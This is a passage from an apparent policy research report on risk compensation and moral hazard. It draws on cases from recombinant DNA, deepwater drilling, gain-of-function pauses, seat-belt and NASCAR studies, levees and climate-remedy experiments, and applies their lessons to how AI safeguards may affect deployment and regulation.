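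NIH eased its rules from January 1979 and again in 1980 and 1982, until most experiments with K-12 needed only the lowest level of containment or none beyond ordinary practice. Critics objected that tests on one virus in one weak strain could not show that the whole field was safe. Still, scientists had now evaluated the hazard and found it smaller than they had feared, which met the committee's other condition for lifting the ban. In October 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria, which the manufacturer grew in volumes far above 10 litres.

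Containment therefore allowed the research to restart, but evidence that the hazard was low did more to let it grow. If the hazard was always small, the early barriers mattered mainly because people believed in them. They let scientists work for several years while the evidence came in, and they would have limited the damage if the hazard had turned out to be serious. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the paperwork for low-risk research.

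### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 people. The crew tried to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed nearly 5,000 feet down, but it failed to seal the well. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012), a review by Congress's audit office, estimates the spill at more than 4.9 million barrels over 87 days.

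On May 28, 2010, Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. A federal court blocked the order on June 22. On July 12 Salazar issued a new one, set to last until November 30, that applied to certain types of drilling equipment instead of a depth. In the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), he gave three reasons and described each as sufficient by itself. Nobody yet knew whether other rigs had the same faults. The industry could not contain a deepwater blowout, as its executives had admitted to Congress. And the response to BP's spill was using so much equipment that too little might be left to respond to a second spill.

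Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. By then his department had issued new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and BP had sealed its well, which freed up the clean-up crews. Containment was less advanced. The major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a containment system but had not yet built it, and the department was still working out how to enforce access to such equipment. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar conceded that government and industry "must do additional work" on containment. Rather than keep the suspension until that work was done, he set conditions for every new permit. Each operator had to show written, enforceable commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that the company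 was following all the rules.

Containment was one reason for lifting the deepwater drilling ban. Another was pressure from business leaders over the ban's economic cost, which PBS's *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling* (2010) mentions. Peter Lehner, executive director of the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), objected on grounds of prevention. In NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), he called the decision premature because investigators had not yet found the cause of the accident.

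The offshore regulator, BOEMRE, approved no deepwater permits for another four and a half months. The first, on February 28, 2011, let Noble Energy drill around the plugs in a well it had begun four days before the explosion (BOEMRE, 2011). BOEMRE's director, Michael Bromwich, said Noble had shown it could drill safely and contain a blowout. According to BOEMRE, industry first showed it could contain a blowout on February 17, and the agency approved six permits in the weeks that followed. BSEE, which took over BOEMRE's safety work in October 2011, counted 165 permits for 46 deepwater wells from mid-February until BP received its own first permit later in October.

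The timing supports the scaling claim. The formal ban ended on a promise of containment, but drilling did not resume until the equipment was ready. Over the same period the regulator approved 37 new wells in shallow water, where operators faced the new safety rules but generally did not have to show that they could contain a subsea blowout. The comparison is rough, because shallow wells are less dangerous and Salazar's later suspension had mostly spared them. On February 17, the day of the industry's demonstration, a federal judge also ordered the department to decide on several delayed permits within 30 days. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2011), summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, described growing pressure from Congress. The department might therefore have issued some of the permits that spring even if the industry had not built the equipment.

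Even so, the suspension would have expired on November 30 with or without a containment system. The first permit came three months later, so the containment requirement kept operators from drilling for longer than the original ban would have, and then let them resume.

### What the capping equipment could do

Two groups of oil companies, the Marine Well Containment Company and the Helix Well Containment Group, supplied the equipment. Its central part was a capping stack, a set of valves about 30 feet tall that weighs roughly 100 tons. Ships lower it onto a leaking well, and engineers close its outlets one at a time. GAO reports that the newest stacks could withstand 15,000 pounds per square inch and work at depths of 10,000 feet. The stacks used proven parts, and a similar device had finally stopped BP's spill.

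Closing a well from the top raises the pressure inside it. A weak well may then burst below the seabed, and oil can leak up through the rock, where a cap can't contain it. The department and the industry developed software to check each design for this risk before drilling began. Operators strengthened their wells as a result on at least 12 occasions, so the containment rule also improved prevention.

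If a well is too weak to close completely, ships have to collect the oil through pipes while another rig drills a relief well. The two groups say they can collect up to 60,000 barrels a day. AFP's *US awards first deepwater permit post-Gulf spill* (2011) gives Noble's worst case as 69,700 barrels a day, so at least 9,700 barrels a day could have escaped if Noble had been unable to close its well, even with every ship in place. The regulator judged that the stack suited this particular well, so the shortfall would have mattered only if the regulator was wrong.

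Readiness was harder to judge because, by January 2012, the department had run only two unannounced drills with a subsea blowout in the scenario and had not tested most operators. Officials reviewed containment plans with a one-page checklist. One item was whether the plan dealt adequately with debris, but the checklist did not define "adequately". GAO concluded that there was "limited assurance" that operators could respond. Oceana (2012), a campaign group that opposed new offshore drilling, gave efforts to improve well containment an F. A capping stack also could not have saved the 11 people killed on the rig, since crews install it only after a blowout.

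Off Alaska, the same requirement kept Shell from drilling down to oil when the company failed to meet it. The department had conditionally approved Shell's drilling in Arctic waters before seeing its final containment plans. In September 2012 a test damaged Shell's containment dome, so the company drilled only the upper parts of its wells that season, well above any oil.

### The pauses on pathogen research

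In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. Its supporters hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Unlike the gene researchers of 1974, both teams already had the obvious technical remedy because they worked in high-containment laboratories.

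On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more able to spread through the air between mammals. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, reports that the pause followed safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at high-security federal laboratories. Because containment failures had helped cause the pause, a promise of high containment was unlikely to be enough to end it.

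The pause lasted more than three years and ended with the adoption of a review procedure. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes a framework under which a multidisciplinary panel examines a project before the government funds it. The panel had to consider whether the laboratory could do the work safely, but also whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a less dangerous experiment could answer the same question. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* asked how scientists should publish their results, an issue that the framework left out and that laboratory containment cannot address. Only a handful of projects went through the review in the following years, so the end of the pause did not lead to rapid growth in this research.

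The Covid-19 pandemic revived the conflict, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), it was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On May 5, in the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), President Trump told officials to revise or replace the policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new one was ready. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal life-science grants for up to five years.

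Officials had 120 days to write that policy and took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) now bans federal funding for seven kinds of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or rebuilding an extinct one, where the consequences for society could be serious. Using a better laboratory does not exempt an experiment that meets this definition. Borderline projects can still receive funding if an independent body reviews them, including their safeguards, and finds that they will not produce a banned result.

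This time, many objections came from people who thought the limit covered too much. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told the magazine that the policy might be either too loose or too strict. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy, including its ban on resurrecting the 1918 flu virus.

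Containment failed to settle this dispute partly because flu researchers wanted to study how a virus becomes more dangerous, so weakening it would usually defeat the purpose. Gene researchers could use a weakened bacterium because they cared about the DNA inside it. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an organism escape. If an escaped weakened bacterium has a 1 in a million chance of spreading, each laboratory would start an outbreak once in a billion years on average. If an escaped flu virus that scientists have made more transmissible has a 1 in 10 chance, the average is once in 10,000 years, and the outbreak might be a pandemic.

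One partial exception began in 2013, when virologists engineered a flu virus that grows in ferrets but that human lung cells suppress. It would allow some of these studies at much lower risk, but the government still imposed its pause the following year.

### Why two bans ended and the third returned

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Pathogen research, 2014 | Pathogen research, 2025 |
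|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who imposed the limit** | Scientists, voluntarily | The Secretary of the Interior | The US government, as a funder | The president, through federal funding |
| **What the technique had to show** | Barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment | That the operator could cap and contain a blowout at that well | No technical standard would end the pause | No safeguard lifts the ban, but borderline projects must rule out a banned result |
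| **Who judged it** | Scientists at Asilomar, then NIH, and residents in Cambridge | The offshore regulator | A government panel, project by project, after the pause | An independent review body, for borderline projects |
| **How long the limit lasted** | Seven months for most work | Four and a half months on paper, nine until the first permit | Three years and two months | A suspension from May 2025, then a ban with no end date |
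| **Whether pressure returned** | Yes, in Cambridge in 1976 and in Congress in 1977, then it faded | Campaigners stayed opposed, but the government did not renew the ban | Yes, after Covid-19 | The limit is still in place |

The scientists of 1974 and the Interior Department both said that containment, which nobody had yet built, could let research and drilling resume. Engineers and biologists therefore knew what they had to produce, and opponents of the ban had a reason to pay for it. Flu researchers had no such terms in 2014, so a laboratory could have halved its accident rate without bringing the end of the pause any closer.

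Who judged the containment also affected how long each settlement lasted. At Asilomar, the scientists who decided that the barriers were adequate were largely those who wanted to do the experiments, and within 16 months the Cambridge city council had reopened the question. The city's own board then imposed stricter terms, which the city kept. The offshore regulator was formally independent of the oil companies but relied on their equipment and tests, and it approved dozens of wells before checking whether most operators could use the equipment they had bought.

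## Measuring whether protection leads people to take more risk, 1975 to 2025

Mine owners opened more dangerous pits once they had Davy's lamp, but nobody measured how much of its protection this offset. Road deaths are easier to study because governments count deaths and miles driven. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers install seat belts for all occupants, dual brakes, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether these rules had saved lives.

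Peltzman used data from the years before the rules to estimate how the death rate depended on economic and other conditions. He then predicted the rate for later years and compared it with the actual one. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, deaths fell among car occupants but rose among pedestrians and motorcyclists. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash.

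*Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014) sets out the economic reasoning. A driver speeds up until the time saved by going slightly faster is no longer worth the added danger. A seat belt makes a crash less serious for the driver, so it becomes worth driving faster. Crashes become more common but less deadly for people in the car, while pedestrians face more crashes with no added protection.

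Peltzman's result depends on his forecast. If traffic was becoming more dangerous for a reason his model left out, the rules could have saved many lives while total deaths stayed close to the prediction. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that several other researchers had found substantially fewer occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the car's type and age. Cars that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more.

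Other evidence supported Peltzman. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor 1993) examined reports of individual accidents and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving probably increase as driving becomes safer.

### Seat-belt laws

New York made seat belts compulsory in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had passed a similar law. Because the states acted at different times, economists could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), collected figures on belt use and road deaths for the whole country from 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths outside cars separately because a driver's belt cannot protect a pedestrian. If more pedestrians die when more drivers wear belts, the drivers have probably become less careful.

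The results depended heavily on the method. This table shows the change in deaths per mile driven that accompanied a 10% increase in belt use:

| Method | Car occupants | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all states and years | 1.1% more deaths | 1.6% more deaths |
| Compare each state with itself over time | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Also count only the changes in belt use that the laws caused | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

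In the simplest comparison, belts seem to increase deaths even among the people wearing them, probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Belt use and deaths then rise together although neither causes the other. Cohen and Einav think this bias misled several earlier researchers who had agreed with Peltzman. The third method avoids most of this bias because the date of a state's law depended more on politics than on recent road deaths.

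Their finding of no significant effect on people outside cars doesn't rule out some compensation. Given the margin of error, a 10% increase in belt use could have cut those deaths by up to about 2.8% or raised them by up to about 2.0%. Roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died in crashes each year, so a 2.0% rise would have meant about 100 more deaths outside cars, while the extra belt use saved about 470 occupants. That would have offset about a fifth of the lives saved, far less than the full offset that Peltzman reported.

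Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated this work and added data up to 2019. They found that occupant deaths fell by 5 to 9% under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Four or more years after such a law took effect, occupant deaths were still about 8% lower, so drivers do not seem to have gradually offset the protection by taking more risk. Most of their models showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. A few models that gave more weight to states with large populations showed an increase, mainly for states that had tightened an existing law.

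### Brakes that help drivers avoid a crash

In *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (2014), Hoy and Polborn model how safety devices change the care that a rational person takes. In their model, a device that makes accidents less harmful, such as a seat belt, always reduces care, because care now prevents a smaller loss. A device that makes accidents less likely can increase or reduce care. Anti-lock brakes may encourage attention, because an alert driver can now stop in time, whereas rumble strips, which wake a driver who drifts off the road, make it less important to stop for a rest.

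A German experiment on anti-lock brakes tested risk homeostasis, an extreme theory that people accept a fixed level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the hypothesis that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run because drivers would become less cautious. The researchers chose these brakes because they had done well in tests but few cars had them yet. Taxi drivers in Munich had about as many accidents with the brakes as without them, which is the result expected if drivers fully offset the added safety by taking more risk.

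The same result could also mean that the brakes helped less on real roads than on test tracks. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many drivers were not benefiting from the system, perhaps because they were physically less able to use it than younger men. Researchers cannot distinguish this from risk compensation using accident totals alone, so they also need to watch how people drive.

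Direct observations of driving have produced conflicting results. Econlib reports studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent people cars with recording instruments for two months. The cars had anti-lock brakes for one month and ordinary brakes for the other. The type of brake made no significant difference to speed, following distance, overtaking or any other measure. But the study used only six cars, and a month may be too short for a driver to learn what the brakes can do. Taxi drivers have more to gain than most motorists from saving a few minutes on each trip, so a strong response among Munich taxi drivers would not mean that everyone responds as much.

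### Stock-car racing

Racing avoids many of the complications of ordinary roads. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the organisers decide what safety equipment every driver must use, and races rarely take place in the rain. Russell Sobel said in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007) that he could in effect watch the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

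*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence in about two decades of NASCAR race records that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) quotes the effect as an increase of about 2% in reckless driving when cars became 10% safer. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars improved, so the increase did not come only from newcomers with a different style. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* describes a later study by Andrew Maness, which covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and put the increase in recklessness at up to 3.8%.

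These responses are large compared with those in the seat-belt studies, but they are far too small to cancel the safety gain. If "10% safer" means a 10% lower chance of injury in each accident, and accidents rise in line with recklessness, then 2% more accidents would bring injuries to 0.90 × 1.02, or about 92% of their previous level. With 3.8% more, injuries would be at about 93%. Accidents would have to rise by 11%, about three times the larger estimate, to cancel the benefit. Sobel and Nesbit likewise concluded that total injuries would go down.

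In 2001 NASCAR required drivers to wear a restraint that stops the head from whipping forward in a crash. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) compared races before and after the rule and found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they credit the restraint with almost eliminating serious injuries to drivers. Counting only driver injuries would therefore miss the added danger to other people.

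Other things changed besides the head restraint. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* reports that tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002, and Building Speed argues that a new championship format later encouraged riskier driving. The format may have caused some of the extra accidents. The earlier study by Sobel and Nesbit is less open to this objection because its main data end in 1993.

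Compensation should be stronger in a race than on an ordinary road. A racing driver gains prize money and position from a risky pass, and fear of injury is one of the main reasons not to try it. A commuter gains perhaps a minute by speeding, and slow traffic, speed limits and repair costs would discourage it even in a perfectly safe car. By the binding-constraint test, reducing fear of injury changes driving more in a race, because that fear often limits racing drivers and seldom limits commuters. Racing drivers with head restraints still have reasons for caution, because a crash can damage the car and lose them their place in the race.

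Formula One drivers showed an even larger response. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in a given accident than to safety changes in general, which fits Hoy and Polborn's prediction for devices that soften accidents. Fear of death may also have restrained drivers more in that decade, when fatal crashes were common, than it did later.

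### Risk per mile and total risk

The seat-belt studies divide deaths by miles driven, and a race has a fixed length. They can therefore detect people driving more dangerously, but not people driving more. Total accidents depend on both:

total accidents = accidents per mile × miles driven

Suppose that a country has 1,000 accidents a year and a new device halves the risk per mile.

| | Accidents per million miles | Miles driven | Total accidents |
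|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 10 | 100 million | 1,000 |
| After it, with 50% more driving | 5 | 150 million | 750 |
| After it, with 150% more driving | 5 | 250 million | 1,250 |

The risk per mile is the same in the last two rows, but total accidents fall by a quarter in one and rise by a quarter in the other. Total accidents would return to their original level if miles doubled. With a device that removes 99% of the risk, miles would have to increase a hundredfold.

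For frontier AI, increased activity is probably the more important response to protection, because scaling includes wider deployment. A developer that trusts a new filter may extend a model from a few vetted partners to the general public, which can increase its use by a far larger factor than drivers increase their mileage. Total harm could then rise even if the rate of harm per request fell. Seat-belt studies cannot show how likely this is, because they measure only what happens per mile.

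Levees, the banks that keep a river off the surrounding land, can encourage people to build on land that can still flood. Without a levee, regular small floods discourage building on low ground. A levee stops the small floods, so the land looks safe and becomes more valuable, and the town can spread across it. A flood high enough to overtop or break the levee can then do much more damage. Geographers call this the levee effect.

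A hypothetical town has 100 houses beside a river. In a typical century, nine small floods each cost $50,000 per house and one great flood costs $200,000 per house, for a total of $65 million. A levee then stops the nine small floods but not the great one. The town's losses fall to $20 million if it stays the same size, but rise to $80 million if it grows to 400 houses. In the larger town, each house is still much safer than before the levee, but total losses are higher and all come from one flood instead of ten.

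To tell whether a levee causes construction behind it, researchers need to compare the protected land with similar land that has no levee. A town that expects to grow has the most reason to build a levee, and might have spread onto the same land without one. Cohen and Einav faced a similar problem with seat belts, because they had to separate the effect of the belts from the danger that makes people wear them.

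Levees also prevent the small floods that remind residents of the danger. Building Speed reports a temporary change in the opposite direction when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks, then returned to normal. Cars had not become safer, but drivers knew that the roads were unfamiliar. Temporary lower speed limits probably also helped, so drivers' caution may explain only part of the fall.

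### When compensation is partial, full or more than full

People compensate little for protection when something other than danger limits what they do, and when they hardly notice the protection. Both are usually true of commuters wearing seat belts, and may be true of cyclists. Schleinitz and colleagues (2018) recorded cyclists who wore a helmet on 56% of their trips, and found that helmet use made no significant difference to speed after controlling for trip length, bicycle type, age and gender. People can respond more when a change in protection is obvious. David Henderson, who wrote the Econlib article, recalls slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 when his young daughter unbuckled her seat belt to reach a book.

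Extra risk-taking can cancel the full benefit of a safety measure when fear of harm had made people much more cautious than they would otherwise be and the reward for taking more risk is high. Early Formula One probably met both conditions. NASCAR drivers also had a strong reason to take risks but offset only part of the benefit, so competition does not guarantee a full offset.

A more than full offset is most likely when people can expand an activity greatly, or when other people bear much of the harm. Hoy and Polborn's model makes the second condition precise. For a small improvement in a device that everyone must use:

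change in each person's welfare = direct benefit + (value of other people's care × change in their care)

Each driver's own loss of care drops out of the formula because drivers had already chosen the level of care at which the effort saved by being slightly less careful would equal the added danger to themselves. They did not take into account the danger to everyone else. Suppose the direct benefit is worth 10 units and each unit of other people's care is worth 3. Everyone is still better off by 4 if others reduce their care by 2 units, but worse off by 2 if others reduce it by 4, even though the device works and is free.

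Welfare here depends on the time and effort people save as well as on accidents. Henderson similarly argues, about Peltzman's result, that a driver who arrives sooner has gained something even if the number of deaths stays the same. Likewise, a company that uses a safeguard to release a more capable model may provide benefits while giving up some of the added safety. Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

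Evidence for a more than full offset is weak. Cohen and Einav cite one study, by McCarthy, in which fatal accidents rose after a seat-belt law, but it relied on a single change in the law, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. Peltzman's finding of a full offset has not held up well in later work on American roads, and the best evidence on ordinary driving shows little or no compensation. The NASCAR studies support his underlying idea that protection leads drivers to take more risk, but they consistently show a partial offset.

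Frontier AI developers resemble racing drivers in some ways, since they compete for position, know what their safeguards are supposed to do and impose part of the risk on others. But a developer short of chips is more like a commuter in heavy traffic, because it has little room to speed up even if its safeguards improve.

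## Whether the promise of a technical remedy weakens support for limits, 2000s to 2026

Studies of drivers show how people behave once they have protection. The claim that safety techniques weaken pressure to limit AI scaling depends instead on whether hearing about a remedy makes people less willing to support limits on the hazard. Climate researchers have studied that question longer than AI researchers have. In 2000 David Keith, who studies climate engineering, used the insurance term "moral hazard" for the possibility that a technical fix for global warming would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

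The worry applies to carbon removal and solar geoengineering. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example with new forests or filtering machines. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. The best-known proposal is to spray sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. This could lower temperatures quickly and cheaply, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in place, and the oceans would keep growing more acidic.

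A remedy could weaken emissions cuts by three routes:

- Individuals may feel less threatened and stop supporting costly policies.
- Governments may bargain for weaker targets because they expect to remove the carbon later.
- Companies may promote a remedy, or adopt a modest one voluntarily, to persuade others that a law is unnecessary.

The review *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?* (2023) reports that scholars disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they define it differently. Most experiments test only individual attitudes. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, a guide to the solar geoengineering debate, cautions that such experiments provide little evidence of how companies and governments might behave.

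### Experiments on climate remedies

In 2017 four researchers reported an online experiment with 984 American adults, some of whom read about carbon removal. Several of the texts made climate change seem less of a threat, and people who felt less threatened supported climate policies less. A text about replanting forests did not have this effect. The researchers were measuring an indirect effect, which is one part of the total:

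total effect on support = direct effect + (change in perceived threat × effect of threat on support)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points and that each point of threat adds 0.5 points of support. Its indirect effect is then to lower support by 0.1 points. If the text also raises support by 0.06 points for some other reason, support falls by only 0.04 points overall. In the 2017 experiment, direct effects partly cancelled the indirect one in some cases. The researchers could not randomly assign how threatened people felt, so the link between threat and support may have other causes. The same four researchers later ran two more experiments, and the University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* describes the results as mixed.

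In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that reading a highly optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", could reduce support for emissions cuts among conservatives and non-conservatives alike. A more moderate description did not reduce support.

Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, used real money because stating support costs people nothing. They gave each of 658 Germans €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which each cost €1 and cancelled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. One group read about climate change and bought 4.0 offsets on average. A second group also read about spraying particles into the stratosphere and bought 4.6. A third read extra text about future warming instead,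 to check whether length alone changed behaviour, and bought 4.2. These differences were not statistically significant. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the group that read about spraying bought about 0.8 more offsets than the first group, a significant difference.

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Support for the tax was 68.7% among those who had first read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among the rest. Here too the gap was significant only after adjustment, which raised it from 3.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

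Both adjustments control for some answers that people gave after reading the text, such as how well they thought the offsets or the tax would work. If the text changed those answers, controlling for them can create a difference that is not real.

A larger American experiment in April 2024 avoided this problem by asking such questions first. Its 2,509 participants read a balanced text about solar geoengineering, a text about cutting emissions, both or neither. None of the texts significantly changed average support for climate policies. For people who read both, the estimate was a rise of 0.053 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner tested messages about both kinds of remedy on about 340,000 people on Facebook. They measured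 support for an environmental group's mission rather than for a policy, and found little effect in either direction except with extreme messengers and wording.

Reading one short text is very different from hearing about a technology for years. In *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025) surveyed people before and after a six-week course. Participants viewed carbon removal more favourably afterwards, but their support for climate policy did not change significantly. The researchers could match the answers of only 29 people, all of whom had chosen to take the course, so they could easily have missed a moderate fall in that support.

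A balanced description of a remedy therefore seems to have little effect on average support for limits, while a very optimistic one can reduce that support. People often hear about an AI safeguard from the company that sells the model, and that company has a reason to describe the safeguard optimistically.

### Why a drastic remedy can increase worry

In the German experiment, 42% of the people who read about spraying the stratosphere said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said it had made them less alarmed. People may infer from a drastic remedy that experts consider the problem severe. They may also fear the remedy itself and want to cut emissions so that nobody has to use it.

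Merk and colleagues favour the explanation that people bought extra offsets because they feared the remedy. People whose alarm about climate change had not risen bought about 0.8 extra offsets, compared with 0.7 among those who had become more alarmed, so greater alarm cannot explain the purchases. People who thought the remedy largely ineffective also bought more, but so did people who had no objection to laboratory research on it, which fear explains less well. Those who believed the remedy would work did not cut back, although under moral hazard they should have cut back the most.

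In the 2024 experiment, people who read about solar geoengineering also became more likely to think that, without emissions cuts, the world might have to resort to unproven technologies with harmful consequences, and less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts. But this pessimism barely affected which policies they supported.

Averages can hide opposite or uneven responses. Cherry and colleagues found that support for the carbon tax rose from 80% to 86% among egalitarians but stayed at 46% among people who favour a social hierarchy. In the 2017 carbon-removal experiment, the reassuring effect was stronger among conservatives. A remedy may therefore strengthen pressure from people who already want limits and weaken it among those who were unsure.

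AI containment resembles a drastic remedy because a developer that describes sealing a model off from the internet also implies that the model could be dangerous outside. The containment dome planned for the Ravenswood reactor did not reassure people living nearby. A filter against harmful requests sounds more routine, so it may reassure people more, even if it protects them less.

### Cheap measures that displace costly ones

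A mild measure does not alarm people in the same way. In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural researchers tested whether offering people a green-energy "nudge" would reduce their support for a carbon tax, a far more effective policy. The nudge signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. The table shows the results of four of the experiments. In the first three, some people could vote only on the tax, while others could also choose the nudge. In the fourth, policy school alumni voted on both, in different orders.

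| Participants and choice | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support when the nudge was available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, with a mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| The same experiment, with a painful description of the tax | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, with the green-energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same experiment, with a pension-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
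| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

Neither gap in the 800-person experiment was significant on its own, but the effect was clear across the environmental experiments. People apparently treated the green-energy nudge as a substitute for the carbon tax because it addressed the same problem. The pension nudge left support for the tax unchanged, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies. Expertise did not prevent the effect, which also appeared among the alumni, more than half of whom said they had held a position in which they influenced public policy.

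In the last experiment, the researchers prevented the effect by explaining how little the nudge would achieve. Without the explanation, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. With it, support rose to 72%, and people still liked the nudge. An AI company that wanted to avoid weakening pressure for limits could likewise state how much risk its safeguard leaves.

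A nudge reduced support much more than solar geoengineering did, likely because it costs almost nothing and has no frightening side effects. People in the nudge experiments could also choose it on the spot, whereas readers of the geoengineering texts only learned that a remedy might exist. An AI filter is probably more like the nudge, since it is already in place and has no visible cost for most of the public.

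### Bargaining and corporate strategy

Governments can weaken limits even if voters do not change their minds. Suppose a country promises to remove a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050 and emits an extra billion tonnes now. If the removal technology fails, the extra carbon stays in the air. One estimate is that such unplanned additions could together cause up to 1.4 °C of extra warming.

*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, the paper on the April 2024 experiment, argues that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research. In a response, the political scientist Olaf Corry (2025) calls that "a huge leap" because it assumes that public opinion is a key factor in whether governments cut emissions. His objection applies equally to AI. A poll could show steady support for limits while ministers use a new safeguard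 as their reason for dropping a bill.

Experimental games are somewhat closer to bargaining because each player's result depends on what others do. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well solar geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were, and found that geoengineering generally increased cooperation on cutting emissions. In an earlier set of games, people who made policy decisions expected others to reduce their efforts once geoengineering was available, which discouraged them from using it. The participants showed no sign of reducing their efforts. Leaders may therefore reject a useful remedy because they overestimate how much others will slacken. But the games are weak evidence about real negotiations because players don't have to protect an oil industry or win an election.

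Companies can also use voluntary measures to prevent stricter regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Hearing about relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. In an article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explains that companies signal they are trying to solve the problem themselves so that costly regulation looks unnecessary.

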